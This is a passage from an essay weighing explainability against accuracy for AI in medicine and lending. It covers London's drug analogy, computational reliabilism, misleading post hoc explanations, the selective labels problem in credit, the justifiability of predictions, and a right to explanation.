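5. Choosing a less accurate model harms patients, through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
6. Therefore medicine shouldn't prefer a model it can explain to a more accurate one it can't, provided that tests have shown the accurate one works for the task.

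London gives examples of theories that misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

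But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard. A drug trial compares patients who get the treatment with patients who don't, while many tests of medical AI only compare predictions with stored records. London wants trials of AI against standard care, tests on several sets of data, and monitoring after a hospital starts using the model. His argument therefore supports a black box that has met all these conditions, which regulators seldom require. How well a model works also depends on each hospital's patients and records, as outside tests of Epic's first sepsis alarm showed, whereas a pill has the same ingredients everywhere.

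London also draws a different lesson from the asthma case than Rudin does. He thinks the mistake was using the models to decide who could go home, which nobody had tested them for, and he recommends approving each model only for specific uses, as regulators do with drugs. That would help, but the Pittsburgh team discovered from reading one of the models that asthma patients were the ones in danger.

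### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why test results can justify trust. They call it computational reliabilism. The basic idea is that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if they can't follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

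- checks of its results against known solutions and real data
- tests of whether the results depend on some questionable assumption in the model
- its record of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts in the field

They also object to using a second program to explain the model. If that program is opaque too, they argue, users have no more reason to trust its explanation than to trust the model itself. They still accept transparency as one more sign of reliability, but not a sufficient one.

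The weak point of any such theory is that reliability depends on which cases are counted together, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, but about only 30 of the 50 who have a rare condition. The model is 95% reliable for patients in general but 60% reliable for those with the condition. A doctor treating one of them needs the lower figure, but she will have it only if somebody tested that group separately. An explanation can sometimes suggest which groups to test.

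Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable prediction settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction, and both are trying to keep the baby safe.

### When explanations mislead

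Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, go further and argue that explanations can leave doctors worse off. A post hoc explanation gives what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. It can also mislead people investigating a mistake by pointing to something that played no part in the model's output. They would rather regulators required clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting doctors change a patient's details to see how the output changes.

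*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an explanation can be useful without being exact, as many simplified scientific models are. The paper cites a study in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's predictions. The maps made radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps gave no clear protection against biased models, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the users. A hospital that plans to show explanations should probably test the explanations as well as the model.

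London and the reliabilists care about outcomes, but Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a model's accuracy is not a sufficient measure of them. A person usually makes the final decision, and an accurate model doesn't always improve it. In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help, and those with the more accurate system did worse, apparently because they made less effort.

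Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people decide when to rely on a model. He admits that common methods such as feature attribution have shown little or no benefit in most experiments. But he notes that people who saw these explanations were also no better at predicting the model's outputs, so the methods may not have explained anything. This defence is fair, but it means his case depends on explanations that mostly don't exist yet. The experiments he cites are stronger evidence for testing the model and its users together, which Babic, Gerke and colleagues also want.

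He advises using AI in ways that let a person explain the decision without mentioning the AI. For example, a model could flag a payslip that doesn't match an applicant's bank statement, and a loan officer could then check both documents and base her decision on what she finds.

### The refused applicants whose repayments nobody sees

London's argument depends on being able to compare a model's predictions with what happened. Babic, Gerke and colleagues limited their argument mainly to health care, partly because medicine has established ways to show that a product works without explaining it. A lender has more trouble checking its model's predictions because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome.

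Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 700, of whom 665 repay and 35 default. It never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid. The lender made the right decision about 965 people if all 300 would have defaulted, but only 665 if all 300 would have repaid. Its accuracy is therefore between 66.5% and 96.5%, and its repayment records can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

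The missing outcomes also make strict lenders look good. Suppose the lender had accepted only the 500 safest applicants and 15 of them had defaulted. Its default rate would have been 3% instead of 5%. But it would have turned away 180 people who repaid along with 20 who didn't, and its accounts would not show this.

A hospital can follow every patient, whether or not its sepsis alarm goes off, which is how researchers in Michigan could count the cases that Epic's alarm missed. But treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, if the warning prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. The hospital can avoid this by running the alarm silently for a while, or by showing it to staff for a random half of patients and comparing the two groups' outcomes. A lender can also run a new model silently, but it will still see repayments only from people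 whom the old model accepted.

### Ways to learn about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to accept some of the 300 at random. Suppose the lender accepts 30 of them and nine default, a rate of 30%. With so few loans, the true rate for the whole group could easily be from 15% to 50%. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $5,000, the lender loses $24,000. Narrowing the range to between 25% and 35% would take about 300 loans and cost about $240,000. The borrowers who default also end up with debts and damaged credit records.

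The lender could save money by accepting only people who narrowly missed the cut-off. This would show whether the cut-off was too strict, but not whether the model was right about the applicants it rated worst.

Reject inference costs much less. It uses the accepted applicants to estimate whether the refused ones would have repaid, for example by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble them. This works only if people with the same recorded facts repay at the same rate whether or not the lender accepted them. The assumption often fails when loan officers decide, because they may notice things that aren't in the data. Suppose officers accepted 50 frequent applicants who had savings elsewhere, and two defaulted. Reject inference would predict a 4% default rate for 100 frequent applicants the officers refused, even if most of them had no savings and 30 would have defaulted.

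If a model makes every lending decision, the lender has a record of everything that affected each one. But if the model refuses everyone above a certain risk, no accepted applicant has a score as bad as those of the refused. The lender then has to assume that the trend among accepted applicants continues among the refused.

A credit bureau can sometimes show how refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. These are real outcomes, but they cover only people another lender accepted, perhaps for a smaller loan or at a different interest rate.

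The reliability argument is therefore much weaker for refusals than for approvals, unless the lender bears the cost of approving some applicants at random. An explanation wouldn't supply the missing repayment data for refused applicants, but it could reveal a doubtful reason for refusing them, which the lender could then investigate.

### An accurate prediction on unacceptable grounds

Suppose the lender does pay for enough random approvals and confirms that 30% of the refused group would default. With the profits and losses above, it loses money on any group whose default rate exceeds about 17%, so refusing this group makes business sense. The model is accurate, yet about 210 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid.

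Each applicant could reasonably ask why the lender put her in a group that defaults 30% of the time. If the reason was her own missed payments, she might accept it. If it was that many of her neighbours had defaulted, she might object that their debts shouldn't count against her. Validation can show that the 30% figure is accurate, but not that it is fair to judge her by her neighbours. A larger test wouldn't resolve her objection, because she isn't disputing the prediction.

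Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, similarly distinguish a model's reliability from its justifiability. They imagine a simple, fully transparent program that ranks patients who need an organ by sensible medical factors, but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this rule, even though everyone can understand it. They conclude that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is both reliable and justifiable, and they apply this to loans as well as medicine.

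Like Górski, they want institutions to justify their decisions, but they would accept good reasons even if those reasons didn't produce the decision. An applicant could then fix the problem she was told about and be refused again.

A lender also can't defend its use of neighbours' defaults unless it knows that the model uses them. The list of inputs may show this, but a postcode or the name of a local shop can carry the same information. Justifying a model therefore often requires explaining it, though perhaps not completely.

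### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues from people's need for what she calls informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them. They need to know the rules well enough to plan around them, challenge mistakes and unfair treatment, and have a say in what the rules should be. The need is strongest where people can't realistically avoid the institution, as with courts, welfare offices and, for many people, lenders.

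One of her examples is an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in half a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. The program would assume she earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and might demand the benefits back. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong and correct their debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

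Even if the program had been right 95% of the time, the people in the other 5% of cases would still have needed a way to find the mistake.

Vredenburgh thinks an institution should describe its rules in broad terms and give the reasons for them, but need not fully explain the model. It should also tell people what generally leads to a good result, such as the habits that help borrowers repay, and give them access to free expert help. She thinks this keeps the burden tolerable, but grants that for some complex models the broad description may be very abstract and somewhat inaccurate. She would rule out such a model if it could seriously harm people or deny them something they are entitled to, and they had no chance to learn how to meet its rules.

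Cordasco and Véliz (2026) reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They argue that when a decision-maker has to discover what matters as it goes along, demanding true, checkable explanations makes its decisions worse. They still think institutions may owe people explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection seems strongest for decisions such as which start-ups to fund. It is weaker for ordinary consumer loans, where readable models have come close to the accuracy of boosted trees.

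In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. In lending, the 300 missing outcomes make this difficult.

### Are loan officers and doctors any easier to understand?

People are opaque too. A loan officer may believe that she refused someone because of his debts when she was actually put off by his accent, and nobody can inspect her brain to check. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is therefore a double standard. Durán and Jongsma use their work to argue that doctors can take responsibility for using AI they don't fully understand, as they already do with MRI scanners. But the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard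 in some situations.

One difference is that people can answer questions. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a black box, but points out that patients can ask a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to evaluate. If a doctor attributes a cough to asthma, a colleague can dispute that claim, however the doctor arrived at it.

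Models are easier to test than people. A bank can run a model on 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A loan officer given the same test would get tired or notice the pattern. But a fault in a model can affect every applicant at once, while one officer's prejudice affects only the people she deals with.

It makes sense to test a model more strictly than a person, because testing it is easier and its mistakes can spread further. But a refused applicant has the same claim to reasons whether a person or a model turned her down, because she needs them just as much. In the US, Regulation B already requires a lender to give its reasons whether a loan officer or a boosted model made the decision. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses computers.

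### Consent and rationing in medicine

Medicine also has decisions that accuracy can't settle. Suppose a model ranks cancer treatments by how long patients are likely to live. The ranking may be perfectly accurate and still be wrong for a patient who would rather have a shorter life with less pain. To give meaningful consent, she needs to know what the ranking measures, what the other options are and what risks they carry. Durán and Jongsma argue that her doctor must be able to explain the treatments but doesn't need to be able to explain the algorithm. That seems right, as long as the doctor knows what the model was designed to maximise.

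Sometimes the patient's main decision is whether to hear the prediction. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu discuss a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining how the model reached its prediction wouldn't make the news less disruptive for someone who didn't want to know.

Explanations matter more when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring them, make an exception for a model that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would use an inherently interpretable model from the start, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for a machine are owed a fair procedure. *"Just" accuracy?*, which disagrees with London, also argues that fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources.

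Doctors may stop treatment because it is futile, meaning it no longer offers the patient any real benefit, or because the hospital needs the resources for someone else. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes with families often arise because nobody has made clear which reason applies. An opaque model could make this worse. Suppose it gives a patient a 5% chance of survival, and years of records show that such estimates are accurate. The family still can't tell from the number whether the doctors think treatment is pointless or want the bed for a patient with better odds.
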